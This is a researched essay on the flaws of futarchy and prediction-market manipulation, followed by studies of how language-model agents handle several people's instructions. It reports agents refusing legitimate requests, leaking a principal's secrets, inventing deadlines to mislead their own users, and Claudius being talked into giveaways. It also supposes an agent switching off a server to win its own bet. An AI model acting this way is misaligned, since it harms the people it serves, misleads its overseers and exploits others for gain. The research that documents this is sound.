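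Suppose a company is worth either $120 million or $80 million, depending on accounts that only its board has seen. The board is considering a $5 million headquarters that will earn nothing, and will build it only if the accounts are good. Traders know all this. They price the company at $115 million if the board builds, because building would show that the company was worth $120 million before the expense, and at $80 million if it doesn't. The prices make the headquarters appear to add $35 million to the company's value, when it actually reduces it by $5 million.

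Even if the traders thought there was a 90% chance that the accounts were good, the prices would still be $115 million and $80 million, because the board's decision would reveal whether they were good. But if the traders had seen good accounts themselves, they would learn nothing new from the decision. They would price the company at $115 million with the headquarters and $120 million without it, which is the right comparison.

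In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees that this can happen, but only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't contain. He recommends letting insiders trade, so that the price reflects their knowledge, or letting the market make the decision directly. He built a worst-case example about dismissing a chief executive, in which following the prices leads to the wrong choice. When he varied the relationship between the company's value with and without the executive, he found that the error was rare.

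Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. This does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones, and he expects it to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random rejection itself, and the headquarters example suggests they would. If the board cancelled one in twenty of its planned buildings at random, about 5% of the companies that didn't build would have good accounts. The price without a headquarters would rise only from $80 million to $81.9 million. A separate market whose bets counted only after a random cancellation would give the correct $120 million, but those bets would rarely count.

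### Putting the market in charge

Letting the market decide removes the board's secret, but traders may still expect news before the decision. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59% chance of being heads. Each coin has a market in shares that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

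Coin A is slightly better, but shares in B can be worth more because the refund protects their holders from much of the bad news about B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A, and holders of B will get their money back. If they discover that B always lands heads, holders of B will collect $1.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this game. The price of B rose to about 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, and Bailey then revealed the truth about B a day before the close. By the close, prices reflected the coins' true chances, so the early error did no harm.

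Dynomight then designed a harder version, in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that it closes and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out. One of these will happen first, with even odds. If *U* is the price of a share in B, then

*U* = ½(0.59 + 0.41*U*) + ½(0.59),

which gives about 74 cents. The first half covers the case where the truth comes out in time, and the second covers the case where the market closes first and the organiser flips B. That mistake costs only one percentage point, but the same formula allows much larger ones. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its shares would be worth 62 cents, still more than A's 60. The organiser would then flip a 45% coin instead of a 60% one whenever the market closed before the truth came out.

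In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He blames this on news arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In the 45% example, waiting for the truth would lead to heads 78% of the time, so "wait" would be worth 78 cents and would win. If waiting were impossible, traders would expect no more news, and B would fall to 45 cents.

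This seems to be a good answer when news arrives from outside. Dynomight replies that traders also learn from each other. A trader who knew the closing price in advance would usually change their estimate, so the fact that an option won is news even without an announcement. A commenter answers that this can't make a bad option win, because the trader whose trade makes it win can't assume that somebody else has checked it. Dynomight accepts this for a bidder who knows they are last, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second to trade.

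MetaDAO's averaging makes this harder to resolve. Hanson wants the decision to depend on prices from a short, announced period, when little news is still to come. An average over the whole trading period includes days when traders still expect news. But shortening the period would make it cheaper to manipulate the price, which the averaging is meant to prevent.

Futarchy has also had a small success on Manifold, where the site's users beat a player called Tumbles 4–3 in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors. Tumbles committed to each move in advance, and the users played whichever move had the highest market price. However, choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

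### Making the worse option win

The trick coin misleads honest traders, but decision markets can also reward a trader for misleading others. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader who doesn't care which option wins can profit by getting a worse one chosen (summarised in Brown and McCormick, 2026, *Carroll Mechanisms*).

Suppose the mapping agent will do whichever job has the better chance of giving the map more users by next June. Shares for route planning cost 80 cents and shares for the repair cost 50 cents. The last trader of the day knows that the true chances are 80% and 70%. If she buys repair shares until they reach 70 cents, both prices will be right and the agent will do the route planning. The market will then refund her purchases, so she will earn nothing for her information.

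She can also sell route-planning shares until their price falls to 69 cents, so that the agent does the repair instead. Her sales don't count, since the agent didn't choose route planning, but her purchases of repair shares do. If she bought 100 of them at an average of 60 cents, she expects to make $10, even though the agent has done the job less likely to succeed.

In the remedy found by Yiling Chen and her co-authors, the agent must give every option some chance of being chosen, and the market must divide gains and losses on the chosen option by that chance. If the agent takes the higher-priced job 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, gains and losses on the lower-priced job are multiplied by 20 when it is chosen. The trader's honest purchase of repair shares now earns an average of 5% × 20 × $10, or $10. Making the repair the higher-priced job would still earn her $10 on those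 shares, but she would now lose money on her sales of route-planning shares. If she had to sell 100 of them at an average of 74.5 cents, she would expect to lose $5.50, leaving her with $4.50 instead of the $10 she would earn by trading honestly.

The drawback is that the agent must sometimes do the job it believes is worse, though here this lowers its average chance of success only from 80% to 79.5%. If the decision were whether to close a hospital, a 5% chance of the wrong option would be intolerable, and traders might doubt that anyone would carry it out.

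The remedy also ties up a lot of money. Someone who buys a 50-cent share on the unlikely job can lose $10, so they must deposit $10. If the share is really worth 70 cents, they gain 20 cents on average, or 2% of the deposit. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* points out that a savings account may pay 4% a year, which gives people little reason to correct a market whose bets might not count. Cutting the chance of the worse job to 1% would make mistakes rarer but raise the deposit to $50 for the same expected gain.

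### How long a pushed price lasts

Defenders of prediction markets often argue that manipulation corrects itself, because other traders can profit from a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly chose whether to push each price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone, then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days. They skipped any market where a push would have cost more than about $2.

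| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders corrected about a quarter of the gap in the first week and then slowed down. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders partly treating the price as evidence, so that a false price changes what they believe. The correction was larger where people had another source of information. In markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. Markets with more traders also recovered faster, though the effect was still visible in the busiest ones.

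Manifold's currency could only go to charity at the time, so traders may not have tried very hard. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore repeated the experiment on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They pushed each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster, but on every day they measured, the prices they had raised were still above the ones they had lowered.

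An organisation that decides within a few days can't wait for corrections this slow. Averaging prices wouldn't help much, since it only removes the effect of brief pushes. But the experiment used small pushes in small markets where nothing depended on the price. Larger pushes might look less believable, and token holders have a direct reason to oppose a proposal that would cost them money.

### The case for a gatekeeper

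Token holders may not oppose a bad proposal strongly enough. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) describes several ways for a proposer to profit from such a proposal under a rule like MetaDAO's. Each requires a pass price at least 2% above the fail price.

Suppose a proposer asks a DAO to pay $1 million to their own consulting company for work it doesn't need. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. To get the proposal passed, the proposer offers to buy any number of pass-tokens at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents each. If other traders sell 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on them but collects $1 million. Opponents would have to sell 25 million to make the scheme unprofitable. If the proposal fails anyway, the market refunds the purchases, so the proposer risks little by trying.

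Holders who dislike the proposal may not sell, because selling pass-tokens means giving up their stake in the DAO if it passes. Letting other people bet against the proposal would bring in more opponents, but these bettors would have to worry that the proposer knows something they don't.

The post also describes schemes that exploit that worry, or that involve no bad work at all:

- A proposer keeps the details of a $750,000 deal secret. It is really worth $150,000, but a sceptic who sees a 40% chance of a good deal behind the secrecy expects to lose $8,400 by selling a million pass-tokens.
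- A proposer promises work that would cost $180,000 to do, for a fee of $300,000. If holding up the price costs only $120,000, they do that and skip the work. They deliver only if opponents make manipulation more expensive.
- A proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign before anyone knows whether it includes a valuable partner. On average the campaign loses $280,000, but it passes mostly when the partner joins, so the pass price is high. This is the trick coin again.
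- A company that supplies the DAO's trading funds asks for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000, and threatens to leave if refused. The threat lowers the fail price to $0.965, so a pass price of $0.99 is enough to win.

These figures are hypothetical, and the first scheme depends heavily on how much the proposal lowers the token's value. One reader objected that a DAO that approves one such payment will probably approve others, so traders would mark the token down much further. He said he would discount a token by 5–10% if the DAO made an overpriced hire that cost it only 1–2%. At a 10% discount, the proposer would overpay by 12 cents per token and lose $1.2 million on 10 million tokens, more than the payment is worth. The reply was that every proposal faces the same rule, so passing one doesn't make the next more likely to pass. But passing one may still reveal that the DAO was already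 vulnerable, which would lower the pass price even though the proposal didn't cause the vulnerability.

Some defences against these schemes work against each other. To counter the advertising campaign, the post recommends following the market's advice and refunding all bets in most cases, and deciding at random and letting the bets count in the rest. If bets counted in 5% of cases and a coin toss decided those cases, purchases of pass-tokens would stand only 2.5% of the time, and the consultant's expected loss would fall from $400,000 to $10,000. Multiplying payouts by forty, as Chen's method requires, would restore the original expected loss, but honest opponents would also need forty times as much money.

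The post's main remedy is to have people review proposals before trading begins and reject those with vague terms, optional promises or threats. It concedes that this again requires the kind of trust that futarchy was supposed to make unnecessary, since reviewers could block their rivals' proposals and admit their own. A reviewer who can only reject proposals has less power than a board, because any proposal they admit still has to win in the market. But in the consulting example, winning cost $400,000 and paid $1 million, so a dishonest reviewer could afford to make their own proposal win.

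## Bets that reward someone for causing the event

A trader in an ordinary prediction market can sometimes profit by causing the event they bet on. In a decision market, a proposer who props up the price is instead trying to change what an organisation chooses.

Suppose a sponsor wants the statue in a town square to be wearing a traffic cone on Saturday morning. Shares that pay $1 if it isn't wearing one cost 90 cents, and the sponsor buys 1,000 of them for $900. Someone else buys the 1,000 opposite shares for $100, puts a cone on the statue on Friday night and collects $1,000. That person gains the $900 that the sponsor loses. Nobody has to post a bounty, and neither of them needs to know who the other is. If the statue stays bare, the sponsor collects the $1,000 instead, so the sponsor loses money only if the statue is wearing a cone.

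Unlike a bounty, a bet pays whoever holds the shares, even if someone else caused the event. If a speculator buys 600 of the cheap shares first, the performer can buy only the other 400 and gains $360. The speculator gains $540 without doing any of the work.

The sponsor doesn't have to want the cone either. A thousand people who each bet 90 cents that the statue will stay bare create the same reward by accident. In the best-documented cases, the payers also created the reward by accident.

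### Changing the act

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, let people bet on which words would come up in Coinbase's quarterly call with investors on 30 October 2025. Under Polymarket's rules, CryptoSlate reports, a word counted if anyone on the call said it. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, ended the call by remarking that he had been following the market, then settled it by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

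Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the total bet on all the words at $84,000, so someone who had known Armstrong's plan could have won only part of that. Armstrong later called the stunt "fun", according to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*. The markets paid as their rules required, because he had said the words.

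American sportsbooks take bets on single baseball pitches, such as how fast the next one will be, or whether it will be a ball (a pitch outside the target zone that the batter leaves alone). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), Emmanuel Clase, a relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, secretly agreed with a group of bettors on what he would throw. On 3 June 2023, they won about $38,000 on a slow pitch that he threw into the dirt. In May 2025, he sent about $2,500 to fund bets on one of his own pitches.

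A jury in Brooklyn convicted Clase on 7 December 2026 of conspiring with the bettors (News 12, *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy*, 2026). The case centred on 20 pitches, 18 of them his, and prosecutors said the bettors won at least $460,000. His lawyers argued that messages prosecutors read as code were about cockfighting. The jury convicted his teammate Luis Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges.

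The indictment describes the money most clearly for one of Ortiz's pitches. It alleges that two bettors staked $13,000 that his first pitch of the second inning on 15 June 2025 would be a ball, that they received $26,000 when it was, and that the two pitchers were to get $5,000 each. If the $26,000 included the stake, as betting payouts usually do, the bettors won $13,000 and owed $10,000 of it in bribes. Given the acquittals, the jury may not have accepted all of the indictment's account.

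Even a pitcher doesn't fully control the result of a pitch. On 28 May 2025, Clase threw a pitch that looked like a ball, but the batter swung at it and the bettors lost about $4,000.

### Changing the report

Some bettors can't affect the event but can try to change the record of it. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, *The Times of Israel*'s military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground near Beit Shemesh without hurting anyone. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count as strikes, according to Briefly's *Journalist Got Death Threats After Enraged Gamblers Demanded He Change a Report*. People who had bet against a strike wanted him to write that only an interceptor fragment had landed.

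In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes how the requests turned into death threats. One message, which Common Dreams (2026) quotes, blamed him for a loss of $900,000. At least one person also offered him a share of the profits. He briefly considered revising the post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but left it unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats.

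The $14 million in the headline of CTech's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter* is the size of the market. The $900,000 is probably a better guide to what one group of bettors stood to gain from a correction, though that figure comes from a man making threats. Fabian had never agreed to settle anyone's bet. A less honest reporter could have bought the cheap shares and edited the post without talking to any bettor.

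When traders dispute a Polymarket result, holders of a token called UMA vote on it. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, citing a friend who had tried working as a voter, claims that controlling this vote would cost far less than the money at stake in the bets it settles. If this is right, a bettor could pay to control the result and would not need to threaten journalists.

### Changing the measurement

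In the most thoroughly documented case, nobody had to threaten or bribe anyone. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. The price comes from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. At first, Polymarket compared a single reading at the start of the window with one at the end.

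Suppose a trader holds 2,000 "up" shares with a 50% chance of winning. In the last few seconds of the contest, she buys $500,000 of bitcoin, which pushes the price up slightly. Soon afterwards she sells it for 0.03% less than she paid, losing $150. If her purchase raises her chance of winning to 70%, her shares are worth $400 more on average, so she gains an average of $250 before fees.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%. The rise was much larger in windows where the contest was still close. In those windows, about a quarter of the price's last-second move also reversed within ten seconds, whereas price moves caused by real news usually last.

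They then selected the 10% of windows with the largest late bursts of one-sided trading relative to earlier trading in the same window. The table shows how often the underdog won.

| Market's confidence in the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins in ordinary windows | Underdog wins when the late burst favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% |
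| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% |

Some of these bursts were presumably honest trading, since any large late order moves the price, whatever its purpose. Dealers who had sold shares might also have been buying bitcoin to protect themselves. But a dealer has almost nothing to protect when one side is more than 90% certain to win, and the late bursts reversed the expected result in about a third of those contests too.

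Dai and colleagues attribute the manipulation to 821 of the roughly 243,000 wallets that traded the contract. In two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the windows with large bursts and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the burst windows. The researchers identified the manipulators by their profits in those same windows, which weakens the $8.2 million as evidence. Their method would also pick up traders who were merely lucky in those windows, and these traders too would break even in the others.

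Stronger evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling on average prices after press coverage of the study. It soon extended the average to 60 seconds, which a ten-second push moves only a sixth as far as it moves the price itself. The win rate of late bursts against a favourite with at least 90% support fell from 27% to 2.5%. That drop doesn't prove much by itself, because averaging would also have reduced the effect of honest late orders. But the extra late trading in close contests disappeared too, and honest traders had no obvious reason to stop.

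A longer window also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same single readings, and late trading around it rose by only about 7%. After fifteen minutes, the price has usually moved too far from its starting point for a small push to matter.

### Which contracts are exposed

Causing an event pays when

*N*(1 − *p*) > *c*,

where *N* is the number of shares the performer can buy, *p* is their average price in dollars, and *c* is the full cost of the act, including the risk of punishment. For the statue, the left side is $900 and the right side is the price of a traffic cone and perhaps a fine.

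Contracts are therefore most exposed when one person can decide the outcome at little cost and the market is deep enough for that person to buy many shares at a low price. A presidential election has a very deep market, but hardly anyone can decide it alone. Armstrong could decide the outcome of his market at no cost, but there was little to win.

Most markets on serious subjects have fairly little trading, but even a few thousand dollars would pay for an act that takes an evening. Asterisk (2026) reports that the median market on risks such as wars and bank failures had $82,000 of trading, and that the median for policy decisions reached $30,000 in 2025. The market over which Fabian received death threats had about 170 times as much trading as the median risk market.

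Punishment is harder to quantify. Anyone calculating Clase's interests would have judged him safe, because he had a five-year contract worth $20 million. He risked it for schemes that earned him thousands of dollars.

An insider's bet on an event isn't evidence that the bet caused it. Someone bet $32,000 that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be captured, just before a secret operation captured him, and reportedly won over $400,000. An Astral Codex Ten commenter who considers such markets dangerous still thought the bet was unlikely to have influenced the operation.

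### When traders expect it

Defenders of prediction markets can reply that traders will anticipate this. If everyone knows that somebody might decorate the statue for money, the shares that pay if it happens will rise above 10 cents.

Suppose one performer can buy 1,000 shares and won't do the job for less than $300. If the shares cost less than 70 cents, the performer gains more than $300 and will certainly act, so the shares are too cheap. If they cost more than 70 cents, the performer stays at home, so they are too expensive. The price settles at 70 cents, with the performer acting about 70% of the time. In general, it settles at

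*p* = 1 − *c*/*N*.

So traders' suspicion cuts the reward from $900 to $300, which is just enough to cover the cost of the act. The statue still gets its cone 70% of the time, though without the market it might never have had one. If the performer could buy 2,000 shares, the figure would be 85%. The price also no longer indicates how likely the event would have been if nobody had bet on it.

The bitcoin market seems to work in a similar way. In Dai and colleagues' model, dealers who suspect that a late buyer is a manipulator raise the price less, so the manipulator doesn't enter every contest. She still profits, and ordinary buyers get worse odds than they should because the dealers can't tell them apart from her.

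People still bet on sport despite its long history of fixing, which suggests that suspicion wouldn't stop them from betting on an event that one person controls, so there would still be money to win. A sponsor who wants the act will also keep selling shares at 10 cents however likely it becomes. Speculators may buy many of these shares before the performer does, but the sponsor can offer more.

### What exchanges and regulators have done

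The Syracuse Law Review reports that sportsbooks now limit bets on single pitches to $200 under a rule that Major League Baseball announced after the indictment. They also exclude such bets from parlays, which combine several bets for a larger payout. At even odds, bettors would need to win 50 bets of $200 to cover $10,000 in bribes. They could spread those bets over many accounts, and the indictment describes one bettor who already used a second account that someone else had opened for him.

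In June 2026, Kalshi began verifying the employment of traders in sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. These checks could catch a Coinbase employee who bets on a Coinbase call. They wouldn't catch the person with the traffic cone, because that person has no connection to the statue before Friday night.

American law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the rule, told exchanges in March 2026 that they were the front-line regulators. Unchained reports that the CFTC also urged them to consult it before listing contracts on events such as an athlete's injury.

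In June, the CFTC proposed a further rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The existing rule flatly bans contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and illegal activity. Under the proposal, the CFTC would decide whether a contract involves one of these subjects and then whether it is against the public interest. According to Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets*, the agency regards narrow events within a game as easier to manipulate than the final result. The agency took comments until 27 July, and a final rule would take effect after 60 days and cover contracts already on sale (Cahill, 2026).

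Sorting contracts by subject makes sense for killings, where even a small chance that a bet will pay for one is too much. An Astral Codex Ten commenter imagines a man who bets $50,000 that his ex-wife will live until their settlement is due, so that whoever takes the other side profits if she dies. But in general, a contract's subject is a poor guide to how exposed it is to manipulation. Contracts on the words used in an earnings call or on the five-minute price of bitcoin don't obviously fit any of the five categories, so the older standard on manipulation would have to cover them. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the proposal also applies only to exchanges registered with the CFTC.

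### Agents that bet on their own work

No AI agent is known to have acted to settle its own bet in any of these cases. Programs probably control some of the 821 bitcoin wallets, since few people would want to trade the last ten seconds of five-minute windows all night. But as with x402 payments, a wallet's address doesn't show whether an AI agent controls it.

The mapping agent could profit by causing an event it has bet on. If it buys shares in "the old-phone fault is gone by Friday" and then repairs the fault, everyone benefits except the people who bet against it. But it could also buy 1,000 shares in "the map goes offline this week" at 2 cents each, switch off the server and collect $1,000 on a $20 stake. The agent alone controls the outcome and can switch off the server in a second, so the project's main protection is that hardly anyone would sell it the shares.

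The volunteer could forbid the agent from betting on anything it can affect, but that would also rule out the useful bet on the repair. A reasonable compromise would be to let it hold only shares that pay when the map works well, though the agent could still leave a fault alone until those shares were cheap, then buy them and fix the fault.

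## How language models treat several people's instructions at once

The mapping agent settles disputes by doing the job that payers put the most money toward. Many assistants that serve several people have no such rule. A company might put one assistant in a channel where the chief executive, an engineer and an accountant all give it work. The model then has to decide whose request to follow based on whatever information about them is in the text.

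### One role for every user

Developers train chat models on conversations divided into a few roles. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds people's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. When several people write, the software usually puts all their messages into the single user role, each preceded by its sender's name.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training does not teach a model to keep one person's wishes apart from another's. The model learns one best reply to each conversation, and the feedback stage typically gives each reply a single score for how much people like it. The standards that connect agents leave a similar gap. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent, a standard for delegating tasks between agents, both assume that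 one person or organisation controls every agent involved.

Developers' rules for ranking instructions help only when people have different roles. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, two employees who share an assistant are both users, so neither has priority by role. The company would have to add its own rule, for example that the chief executive outranks the engineer.

### A simulated office

Yang and colleagues gave 26 models rules of this kind and measured how well they applied them, using three tasks with simulated office staff.

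In the first task, each person has an authority level, from 1 for an intern up to 9 or 10 for an executive. When requests conflict, the model should follow the person with higher authority, and it should otherwise satisfy everyone. In 304 scenarios, the model lists the requests it accepts. If it should accept five requests, and it accepts four of them plus one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5), or 80%. In another 1,298 scenarios, the model writes the response itself, and a program checks whether the response meets requirements such as being under 100 words.

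In the second task, the model guards a restricted document and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get it, sometimes by faking authorisation or claiming an emergency. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing, and the service score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for.

In the third, the model arranges a meeting and succeeds if every required person can attend. In half of these scenarios, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

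| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Service | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
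| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models almost always choose the right requests when they are told who outranks whom. OpenAI's models improved at this from 57.1% with GPT-5.2 to 96.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining errors may soon disappear.

Models have more trouble carrying out requests that conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of requirements when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the conflict, but one of their checks casts some doubt on this. They gave four models only the top-ranked person's request, which should have raised scores if conflict was the cause. The score rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For some models, the drop may instead occur because the scenarios with conflicts contain harder requests.

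Models can also apply their own assumptions about who has authority. In one variant, people with junior job titles had the most authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower than when titles matched authority, while three other models scored about the same in both cases.

### What changes when other people are present

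When attackers and legitimate users shared a conversation, GPT-5.2 leaked no secrets but served only 60.3% of authorised users. When Yang and colleagues tested it with one person at a time, it served 99.5% of authorised users but leaked secrets in 32% of conversations with attackers. The model seems to set one level of caution for the whole conversation instead of one for each person.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. Its privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several people, but by only 7 when it faced the attacker alone. Even Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. A test with only one request for the secret would miss most of this decline.

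Meeting scheduling gives the clearest evidence that the main difficulty is keeping different people's information separate. When a single organiser answered from everyone's calendars, with the same constraints as before, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models checked. Llama 3 70B once announced that a group had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although one participant had just said he couldn't come then. The simulated staff probably caused some failures, since success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

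It's less clear what would help. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking who was speaking, and the privacy and service scores hardly changed, but all three still put every speaker in the same role. A verified list of people and their authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6.

### Loyalty to someone outside the conversation

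Some agents spend most of their time talking to a person they don't work for. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The owner is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and has told the agent to keep that minimum secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would take, the agent tells him.

Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, contains 75 such situations. An agent can fail by revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, hinting that the owner is in a hurry, writing the secret into a document or exposing a third party's information. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from its own principal, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

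Nine of 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. Li and Shi call these rates "harm", which is misleading for the last three models because they mostly failed by refusing to help. Those three neglected a legitimate request in 67% of runs and leaked a secret in 3%, while the nine better models neglected a request in 14% and leaked a secret in 12%.

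Li and Shi tried several ways to improve loyalty, including a prompt with seven rules. The prompt told the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose credentials and deadlines prove nothing. It also told the agent to refuse without naming what it is withholding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is one. The prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% but made no significant difference across the nine better models. It made the over-cautious ones worse, raising GPT-5-mini's failures from 44% to 76%.

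The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for an outsider. This happened in 9 of 12 situations designed to provoke it. Labeling each message as coming from the principal or an outsider cut that to 3, and the labels still worked when the outsider tried to fake one. This is modest evidence that separate roles for different people would help.

After a small model was trained to imitate a larger one that had the rules in its prompt, the small model's failures fell from an average of 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108. By a second judging model's count, they fell only from 42.6 to 41.4, so the improvement may not be real.

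None of the versions Li and Shi tried had both few leaks and few refusals. They suspect a structural limit, but that may be too pessimistic. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models against an opponent that tried to infer private facts from each reply. The reward was task success minus half the leakage, so a model that refused everything earned little. In models with 8 billion parameters, leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, while task success rose by up to 11. But those figures come from single replies, whereas Li and Shi's agents faced pressure over several turns.

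In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations and found that the side whose user could give advice and approve the deal during the negotiation earned 13.7% more on average. But its agent misled or improperly pressured the other party about twice as often, and in 14.3% of games it did the same to its own user, for example by inventing a deadline. When the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared but the bad behaviour continued.

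### A shop with too many friends

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a model received instructions from a business and requests from its paying customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, made it the owner and told it to generate profits. Customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, sent it requests over the office messaging system.

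One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. But customers who argued for discounts got them, and some got goods for free, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's value to cubes sold at a loss.

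The mapping agent would have taken the $100 immediately. Claudius had been told to make money, but persuasive messages often influenced it more than generous offers did. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to please whoever was writing to it.

In the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and let it collect payment before ordering. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and the loss-making weeks mostly stopped.

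Seymour, the new chief executive, probably deserves little of the credit. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Anthropic thinks that making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more, and the staff had also grown tired of haggling.

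Claudius remained easy to fool. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then announced that Mihir, the employee who had suggested the name, was the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to intervene. Claiming these votes required no extra accounts, which a Sybil attacker would normally have to create.

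Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run store in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that this store was also losing money, but the main problem it describes is a lack of customers, so the store offers little evidence of how an agent handles competing customers.

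### Does a larger payment change the answer?

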